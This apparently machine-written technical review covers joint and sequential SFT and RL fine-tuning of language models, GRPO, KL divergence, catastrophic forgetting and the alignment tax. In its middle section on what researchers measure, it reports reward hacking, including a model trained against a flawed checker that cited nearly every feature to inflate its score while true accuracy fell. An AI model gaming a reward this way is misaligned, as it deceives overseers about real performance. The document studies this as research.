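# Joint and sequential supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, and the alignment tax

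## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the ways to combine them

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete long calculations, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability of demonstrations, which are fixed answers that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. When a program such as an answer checker or a test suite does the scoring, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

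Most developers run a complete SFT stage and then a complete RL stage. Developers of instruction-following models had adopted this order by 2022, and DeepSeek also used it for its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Since 2025 many researchers have proposed joint training, which updates the weights using both demonstrations and the model's own scored answers in one stage. They argue that when the stages are separate, each one damages what the previous one taught. Researchers had raised this worry earlier, and since 2021 they have used the term "alignment tax" for the general ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended.

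### What each method optimises

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. RL researchers call this distribution the policy. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the demonstrations and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ their prompts. The loss is low when the model gives every demonstration a high probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a demonstration is correct, which is why, as Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, point out, developers usually filter out the wrong ones first.

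RL maximises the expected reward, usually minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of RL. The KL divergence measures how far the current model's distribution over answers is from the frozen model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is optional. Lambert's post-training lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists several 2026 recipes that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

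*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the SFT and RL updates in a single form. Both take some text, compute the direction in weight space that would make each token more probable, and multiply it by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from the demonstrations and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the text comes from the model, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

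The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another identity, in which the SFT update equals an RL update where the demonstration receives a reward of one divided by the probability the model currently gives it, and every other answer receives zero. A demonstration with a probability of one in a thousand therefore has an implied reward of 1,000. This helps explain why SFT can change a model substantially when the demonstrations are unlike anything it would write.

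### Where the training text comes from

Papers often blur the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning with the one between online and offline learning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define on-policy learning as learning from rollouts, which are answers the current model has just produced, and off-policy learning as learning from any other text. An offline method uses a fixed dataset, while an online method keeps gathering new data during training. SFT on demonstrations is offline and off-policy, while standard RL is online and on-policy. Data can also be online but off-policy if a trainer stores rollouts for later use. For example, a rollout collected online in round 3 is off-policy by round 10.

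The source of the training samples matters even when the loss stays the same. Shao and colleagues tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and SFT trains on those. One version took all its samples from the initial SFT model, while the online version took them from the current model as training progressed. The two performed similarly early on, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but the online version performed clearly better later.

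### A worked example of GRPO

Most of the RL in the studies ahead uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. Shao and colleagues introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts, scores them, and gives each rollout an advantage:

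$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 1 rollout in a group of 8 is correct, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout with weight 2.65 and lowers the probability of every token in the others with weight 0.38. (Hugging Face's course material uses the sample standard deviation, which would give advantages of 2.47 and −0.35.) A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group are correct. With 4 correct out of 8, the advantages are 1 and −1.

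GRPO also limits the size of each step. It divides a token's probability under the new weights by its probability when the model sampled it, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1.

If all 8 rollouts are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term, if there is one, then contributes a gradient. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with 8 rollouts per question, in which a hard question adds nothing to the update and an easy one receives more rollouts than it needs. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, 92 per cent of its groups of 8 will contain no correct answer. With 64 rollouts per question, the number Shao and colleagues used, 53 per cent of groups will still contain no correct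 answer.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation across checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative test performance (r = −0.86). This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a poor checkpoint fails more problems whatever made it poor. But it follows from the arithmetic alone that RL of this kind cannot teach a model to solve a problem that it never solves by chance. Demonstrations are meant to fill that gap by giving the model a correct answer whether or not it could have found one itself.

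### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The average runs over $P$ alone, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The demonstrations use each half the time, while the model gives A 99 per cent and B 1 per cent. Averaging over the demonstrations (the forward direction) gives 1.61 in natural logarithms, and averaging over the model's own answers (the reverse direction) gives 0.64. As the model's probability for B shrinks towards zero, the forward figure grows without limit, because half the demonstrations are answers to which the model gives almost no probability. The reverse figure never passes 0.69, because the model almost never writes B, so the discrepancy on B adds almost nothing to the average.

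SFT minimises the forward divergence. Its loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, so training pulls the model up from 1 per cent on B until it matches the 50 per cent in the data. RL with the penalty minimises a reverse divergence towards a different target, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference:

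$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The target is the frozen model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by their total, the normaliser $Z(x)$, so that they sum to one. In the example, both answers earn the same reward, so both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. The target is still 99 to 1, and the RL objective does not favour making B more common.

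If only B is correct in the example, the tilt with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies B's weight by about 22,000, and the target puts more than 99 per cent on B. To reach that target, the model must first sample B, which it does in only 8 per cent of groups of 8. An answer to which the frozen model gives no probability stays at zero under any tilt. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that RL improved their model's accuracy when it took a majority vote over many answers, but not its coverage (pass@k), the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They interpreted this as RL promoting correct answers already within the model's reach rather than adding new ability.

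Lambert points out that RL is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL only when it includes the KL penalty. Even without the penalty, on-policy sampling biases RL towards solutions near the starting model.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show that RL can preserve old abilities better than SFT, even though SFT spreads probability over everything in its target and RL concentrates it. The model consists of bell curves on a line, with one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT preserves more when the policy is a single bell curve. By the time the policy covers 90 per cent of the new curve, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under SFT (forward KL) and 0.70 under RL (reverse KL). With two bell curves in the policy, the result is reversed. SFT loses 0.12 of the old overlap, because the demonstrations come only from the new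 task and nothing in the data holds the old curve in place, while RL moves one curve to the new task and leaves the other almost unchanged. A language model with many separate skills is presumably more like the two-curve case, but a toy model this simple can only suggest a mechanism.

### What researchers measure

A fine-tuning method can raise accuracy on its target task but do harm elsewhere. Four kinds of harm recur in this literature, under partly overlapping names.

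Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through later training on something else. The usual measurement is a set of old benchmarks, taken before and after. Chen and colleagues train on one task, test on the others, and average the drop:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(a_j - b_j\right),$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the model's accuracy before and after training on the $j$-th of $M$ tasks outside the training target. They report it beside the gain on the target, since a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. *RL's Razor* (2025) follows the same logic and trains dozens of models with different settings, so as to compare forgetting at equal levels of new skill.

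In practice, the alignment tax is forgetting in which the later training is alignment, and it is calculated in almost the same way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the aligned model's average score from the reference model's and calls the result catastrophic forgetting. Two papers can therefore report different taxes for the same model because they use different baselines.

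The choice of tests matters at least as much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers in eight runs and tested it on three tasks. Scores fell by an average of 30.16 points on routing, 3.52 on JSON output and 0.55 on extraction, a loss the paper treats as undetectable. A single average over the three tasks would have hidden these differences.

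Plasticity is a model's capacity to keep learning, which a benchmark score does not measure. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an SFT model's ability to improve under later RL, and measures it by running RL from several SFT checkpoints and comparing the gains. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.2 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after 2 passes through the demonstrations and 15.8 per cent after 32, but RL then improved the longer-trained model much less. Low entropy, which means that the model's next-token probabilities are less spread out, was a warning sign before RL began. Entropy was 0.184 after moderate training and 0.024 after excessive training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) defines plasticity as the speed of further learning. The two definitions may disagree, because a model could improve slowly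 and still reach a high score.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) says that it happens in RLVR when a model exploits flaws in the checking procedure. Detecting it requires a true score to compare with the proxy used in training, and no such score is available for most tasks.

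Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where the true score can be computed. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and an exact procedure identifies which features of the request determined the decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a flawed checker, which gave credit when the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, and the flawed checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With another checker, which scored only whether the decision was right, every rollout soon passed, so the advantages fell to zero and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

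Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to this kind of failure than learned reward models. That is plausible when the answer is a number, but for other tasks the program that checks the answer is itself a proxy, as it was in this experiment.

### Forms of combination

The sequential pipeline, SFT then RL, uses each source of text once and in order. Cheng and colleagues list the data it discards: SFT never uses incorrect demonstrations, RL drops the correct ones, and each new batch of rollouts replaces the last even if the model could still learn from the old scores. Some developers keep the SFT stage short and treat it as a cold start, meant only to give RL a usable starting model.

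Some methods keep the SFT and RL losses separate and alternate between them during training. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which interleaves RL with SFT on the hardest questions, where GRPO is most likely to return zero advantages. Another method in their survey applies RL if the model's rollouts succeed often enough and SFT otherwise.

A tighter combination puts both losses into a single update,

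$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL objective with its sign reversed and $\mu$ sets the share of imitation. The share may stay fixed, follow a schedule or respond to the model's progress. Much of the difference between the methods of this family, such as SRFT and AMFT, lies in how they set the weights.

Demonstrations can also go inside the RL group. If all 8 rollouts on a question fail and the trainer replaces one with a correct demonstration, the advantages return to 2.65 for the demonstration and −0.38 for each failed rollout, so the question provides a training signal again. LUFFY mixes whole reasoning traces from a stronger model with the model's own. Prefix-RFT supplies only the opening of a demonstration and lets the model finish it. Both have to account for the demonstration text, because GRPO's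 clipped ratio is designed for text that the model itself has just sampled.

The most thorough proposals use one loss over a mixture of data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordinary SFT loss to everything, including pretraining text. For RL, it applies that loss to the model's own correct answers. If 1 rollout in 8 is correct, that rollout gets a weight of 8 and the other seven get zero, so training ignores wrong answers, whereas GRPO would make them less likely. Training is then defined by the proportion of each data source over time, and the sequential pipeline is the special case that uses one source at a time.

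Cheng and colleagues start from the reward-tilted reference instead. It assigns each answer a target log-probability, and they train the model to hit that target by minimising a squared error:

$$\ell = \left(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - t(x,y)\right)^2, \qquad t(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \hat{Z}(x) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $t$ is the target and $\hat{Z}(x)$ is an estimate of the normaliser from samples of the frozen model. The target does not depend on who wrote the answer, so correct demonstrations, failed ones, fresh rollouts and old rollouts can all sit in one buffer. The mixture still matters, because it decides which answers the model trains on and how often.

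### The two claims

Advocates of joint training claim two benefits beyond higher accuracy, the first being that the model forgets less. In sequential training, the model doesn't practise on the demonstrations during RL, and a later SFT stage doesn't reinforce what it learned from RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does and proposed that it overwrites RL's smaller changes. Training on both sources together should help the model retain what it learns from each. However, the same paper notes that earlier joint methods took no explicit steps against forgetting, and joint training still includes the SFT loss, which pulls the model towards text it didn't generate. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing joint training with well-run sequential training on the same data,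 using benchmarks of earlier abilities as well as the target task.

The other claim is that joint training is harder to hack, because demonstrations keep the model near answers that solve the task honestly. Two papers offer some indirect support. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites work in which limiting how far a policy can move also limits reward hacking. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) shows a run in which the reward rose while the success rate stayed low or flat, and reports that such hacking occurred when RL started from the base model or an early SFT checkpoint. That result supports including enough demonstrations somewhere in training, but a full SFT stage before RL would provide them just as well. Testing whether joint training itself reduces hacking requires comparing it with RL after a completed SFT stage, using the same flawed checker for both and measuring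 true task success separately.

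## The alignment tax and the first joint objectives, 2021 to 2024

### Measuring the cost of a prompt

Early measurements of the alignment tax involved no reinforcement learning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and asked whether aligning a model would make it weaker than an unaligned one. They put a 4,600-word prompt before each input, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the tax is the benchmark score without the prompt minus the score with it.

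The prompt's effect depended on the size of the model, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of Python exercises, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax at every size. That tax is hard to interpret because changes in formatting moved the scores much more than the prompt did.

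Askell and colleagues also trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, a technique they called context distillation. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(x \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $x$ text from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data. The model learns to behave as if the prompt were always there. This too cost a little on LAMBADA. It is a mild form of training, because on ordinary text the target is close to what the model would have predicted anyway, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still carry a cost.

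### InstructGPT and the pretraining term

A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found an alignment tax when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT. They first ran SFT on demonstrations from hired labellers, then applied RL from human feedback (RLHF). The labellers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO later simplified, to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

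Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Each cell in the table gives a 175-billion-parameter model's score without worked examples in the prompt, then its score with them.

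| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

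Some of the loss occurred before RL. On DROP without examples, the PPO model scored 14.5 points below GPT-3, and the SFT model had already lost 11.7 of those points. The columns do not isolate the effect of each stage exactly, because PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table had trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO's starting model had trained for two, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in.

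Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove the tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models that are better at these tasks. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

The first expectation is the usual RL objective with a KL penalty towards the SFT model, scaled by $\beta = 0.02$. The second is the pretraining objective, scaled by $\gamma = 27.8$, which increases as the model gives higher probability to text from GPT-3's pretraining data. For each minibatch, the trainer added the PPO gradient and $\gamma$ times the pretraining gradient before updating the weights.

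PPO-ptx combined offline and online training in a joint objective three years before the wave of such methods that began in 2025. Each update used both fixed text and fresh rollouts, as in the weighted sum of RL and SFT losses that many later methods use. Unlike those methods, PPO-ptx took its fixed text from the pretraining data, and OpenAI used the demonstrations only in the SFT stage.

The added term recovered most of the lost performance. With examples in the prompt, the SQuAD score returned to GPT-3's level and the HellaSwag score rose above it. Translation recovered about three-quarters of its loss. The DROP score without examples barely changed and stayed slightly below the SFT model's. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of RL for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SQuAD and DROP scores still declined over training despite the added term, from above GPT-3's scores to slightly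 below them.

PPO-ptx also doubled the training time, because it used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. The largest PPO-ptx run still took far less computation than pretraining, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried increasing the existing KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, instead of adding the pretraining term. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the default, performance on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered both benchmarks with a modest loss of reward.

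The formula suggests that this is because the KL penalty is averaged over the model's answers to the training prompts, so it constrains the model only on text of that kind. More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English, and a penalty on English answers to customers' requests does little to constrain directly how the model translates French. The pretraining term, by contrast, applies to whatever the original corpus contained. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that the pretraining data was critical for keeping the old abilities.

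Even with the pretraining term, the KL penalty was still needed to limit how far the model moved in pursuit of reward, and so stop it from over-optimising the reward model, a form of reward hacking. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Demonstrations might limit over-optimisation better than pretraining text, since they show the model how to answer prompts.

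Mixing in pretraining text to preserve a model's abilities can also bring back faults its developers wanted to remove. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, plain PPO raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 31 to 55 per cent under the standard prompt. With PPO-ptx, the share fell back to 30 per cent. The largest model kept most of its improvement, scoring 71 per cent with PPO-ptx and 76 with plain PPO, compared with 28 for GPT-3.

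### Averaging the weights before and after

PPO-ptx requires the pretraining data, which developers often do not release. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) mainly studied remedies that do not need it. They ran SFT on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. Their main experiments used repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using a reward model to select the best answer to each prompt. They checked some of the findings with PPO and a method that trains on fixed preference pairs.

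As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation fell steadily. Scores on common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell, so a single measurement partway through training could have shown an alignment bonus. Lin and colleagues measured the tax relative to the SFT model, so their figures exclude any losses from SFT itself. Ouyang and colleagues had compared their models with the pretrained model.

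The remedies they compared were:

- stopping RLHF early;
- penalising distance from the SFT model's weights;
- training only a small set of added weights, known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA);
- penalising differences between the new model's outputs and the SFT model's;
- averaging the weights, either during training or once at the end.

All of these reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward in exchange. The useful comparison is therefore how much ability each method keeps at a given level of reward. On that measure, a single average at the end beat nearly everything else. If $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta$ the model after it, the average is

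$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It needs no further training, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ on a finished model.

Lin and colleagues also tested replay, which mixes pretraining text into the alignment training much as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They noted that this text was only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining corpus. The result does not show that PPO-ptx is worse than averaging, because OpenAI had found a ratio of four too low and used eight. However, the two experiments used different models and algorithms.

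Why should an average of two networks work at all? Lin and colleagues offer a simplified model in which each network relies on $n$ features of the input, each feature fails with probability $p$, and the two networks have $n_o$ features in common. They compare averaging when the two tasks are similar with averaging when they are unrelated. The extra benefit in the similar case is

$$G(m) - G(n), \qquad m = \frac{2n^2}{n+n_o},$$

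where $G$ is a function, dependent on $p$, that rises with the number of features. If the networks share no features, $m$ is $2n$, as if one network had twice as many features. If they share all of them, $m$ equals $n$ and the difference is zero. Averaging helps, on this account, when two networks have learned different ways to do related work.

Lower layers of a language model hold basic features such as word representations, which are useful for both translation and conversation. The theory therefore predicts that averaging helps most in those layers. To test this, Lin and colleagues split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the lowest block raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. This result supports the explanation, although the theory concerns a one-layer classifier and other explanations could lead to the same prediction.

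Lin and colleagues then gave each block its own ratio, choosing the ratios that maximised reward while holding their mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained on preference pairs, this slightly raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10 to 9.32 per cent, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The recommended setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ is puzzling, because the formula as printed then gives the weights from before RLHF an 80 per cent share, which is large for a setting that is said to leave alignment unharmed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

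### Alternating between demonstrations and preference pairs

Weight averaging accepts sequential training and repairs the result. In October 2024, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM argued that the sequence itself was the problem. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied SFT together with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from human preferences without a reward model or any sampling. Each training item contains a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_\ell$. For one item the loss is

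$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_\ell)}\right),$$

where $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model to its probability under a frozen reference model, $\rho_\ell$ is the same log-ratio for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference does.

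Their theory assumes that the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of bounded numbers describing the prompt and answer. This is what happens when only a model's final layer is trained. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then reduce to a linear function of $\theta$, and both losses are convex: each is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. A weighted sum

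$$f_{\text{mix}} = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$$

is convex as well, and its lowest point is the best compromise for a given $\lambda$. Sequential training never looks for that point. During the second stage, the gradient contains nothing about the first loss, so the weights keep moving towards the second optimum however much damage that does to the first.

Fernando and colleagues prove that the damage can be permanent. They show that some datasets exist for which sequential training, with equally many steps in each stage, stays a fixed distance above the best mixed loss however long both stages run. The proof constructs one example with a single weight, one preference pair and one demonstration. After simplification, its losses are

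$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\right), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}} = \log\left(1+e^{-\theta/2}\right).$$

DPO pushes $\theta$ down and SFT pushes it up. When the two losses are weighted equally, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$, where the mixed loss is about 2.58. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. A long DPO stage takes $\theta$ below −10, and the SFT stage then moves it back to 0 or higher, where the mixed loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. The objectives conflict because both depend on the same weight, even though the datasets use different prompts and don't contradict each other.

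This result is narrower than the claim that sequential training is suboptimal. The proof applies DPO before SFT, which reverses the usual order for building a chat model, although that order does describe later fine-tuning of an already aligned model. The proof works through only $\lambda = 0.5$, while the theorem covers every intermediate value. The SFT stage also passes through −5 on its way back from −10 to 0, and stopping there would have reached almost exactly the best compromise. The example therefore shows a failure of sequential training with a long second stage, which a developer could avoid by monitoring both losses.

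It is also uncertain how strongly real datasets conflict. Fernando and colleagues compared the most similar prompts across their demonstration and preference data and found that some had very different answers. They describe this evidence as less conclusive than the constructed example.

Minimising the mixed loss directly takes more time and memory, because both losses must be computed at every step. The paper proposes two methods that need less of both. At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise, so on average its steps follow the gradient of the mixed loss. Under the convexity assumption, the expected gap between its mixed loss and the minimum shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of steps $T$ grows.

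MAXRIGHT chooses according to progress. It compares

$$\lambda\left(f_{\text{DPO}} - f_{\text{DPO}}^*\right) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)\left(f_{\text{SFT}} - f_{\text{SFT}}^*\right),$$

where the starred values are the lowest losses reachable by training on each objective alone, and takes a step on whichever is larger. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model is 0.4 above the best DPO loss but only 0.1 above the best SFT loss, it takes a DPO step. Finding the starred values requires separate training runs. To save memory, the practical version evaluates both losses only every ten steps and relies on stored values in between. When the researchers stretched the interval to 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives. The paper gives no convergence theorem for MAXRIGHT.

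The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to reference answers from the preference dataset. The three numbers in each cell are for $\lambda$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For sequential training, they are instead for three passes of SFT and one of DPO, two of each, and one of SFT and three of DPO.

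| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Mixed loss | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

The largest gains over sequential training were 2.8 points on MMLU and 31 points in win rate. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training, while the mixed loss took up to 58 per cent longer. The MMLU advantage is unreliable, since two of the six results for the new methods are below the matching sequential score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classes the forgetting that Fernando and colleagues found as low, at about 2 per cent on MMLU, in its table of earlier studies.

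 classes the forgetting that Fernando and colleagues found as low, at about 2 per cent on MMLU.

The win rates are harder to dismiss, but the theory does not clearly explain them. Sequential training ended with DPO in this experiment, so it should have favoured the preference data, yet it did much worse than the joint methods when judged against answers from that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo may rate the style of the GPT-4 demonstrations more highly, and the DPO stage had partly erased that style. The comparison was also uneven, because the joint methods stopped once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule of this kind.

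Experiments on Pythia-1B, a smaller open model, fit the theory better. When SFT came last, the sequential models leaned towards the demonstrations even after five passes of DPO and one of SFT. When DPO came last, sequential training reached a lower DPO loss.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments transfer directly to SFT followed by RL on fresh rollouts. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while in RL the training text changes with the model. The RL objective also lacks the convexity that the proof needs, even in the simplified setting. Suppose a model chooses between a correct and a wrong answer and gives the correct one probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its expected reward equals this probability, which is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither convex nor concave, and is almost flat where the model rarely answers correctly. Proofs for SFT and RL followed only in 2026.

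The training loss of a real network is not convex either. The features $\phi$ stay fixed only if the layers below the output do not change, and Fernando and colleagues trained added weights inside the attention layers in their experiments. A large network may have many weight settings that fit the demonstrations equally well, some of which also fit the preference data, so a second stage need not undo the first. ALRIGHT's convergence guarantee depends on the same assumption, so the main evidence for using it on a language model is the measured results.

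## The cold-start pipeline and the forgetting measured in it, 2025

### Reasoning without demonstrations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. R1-Zero had no SFT stage. Its developers suspected that human demonstrations would limit what a model could discover, and they argue in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

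To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. The reward combined two rules, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The KL penalty was weak, and its reference model was replaced with the latest weights every 400 steps, so after the first 400 it no longer measured divergence from the original model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

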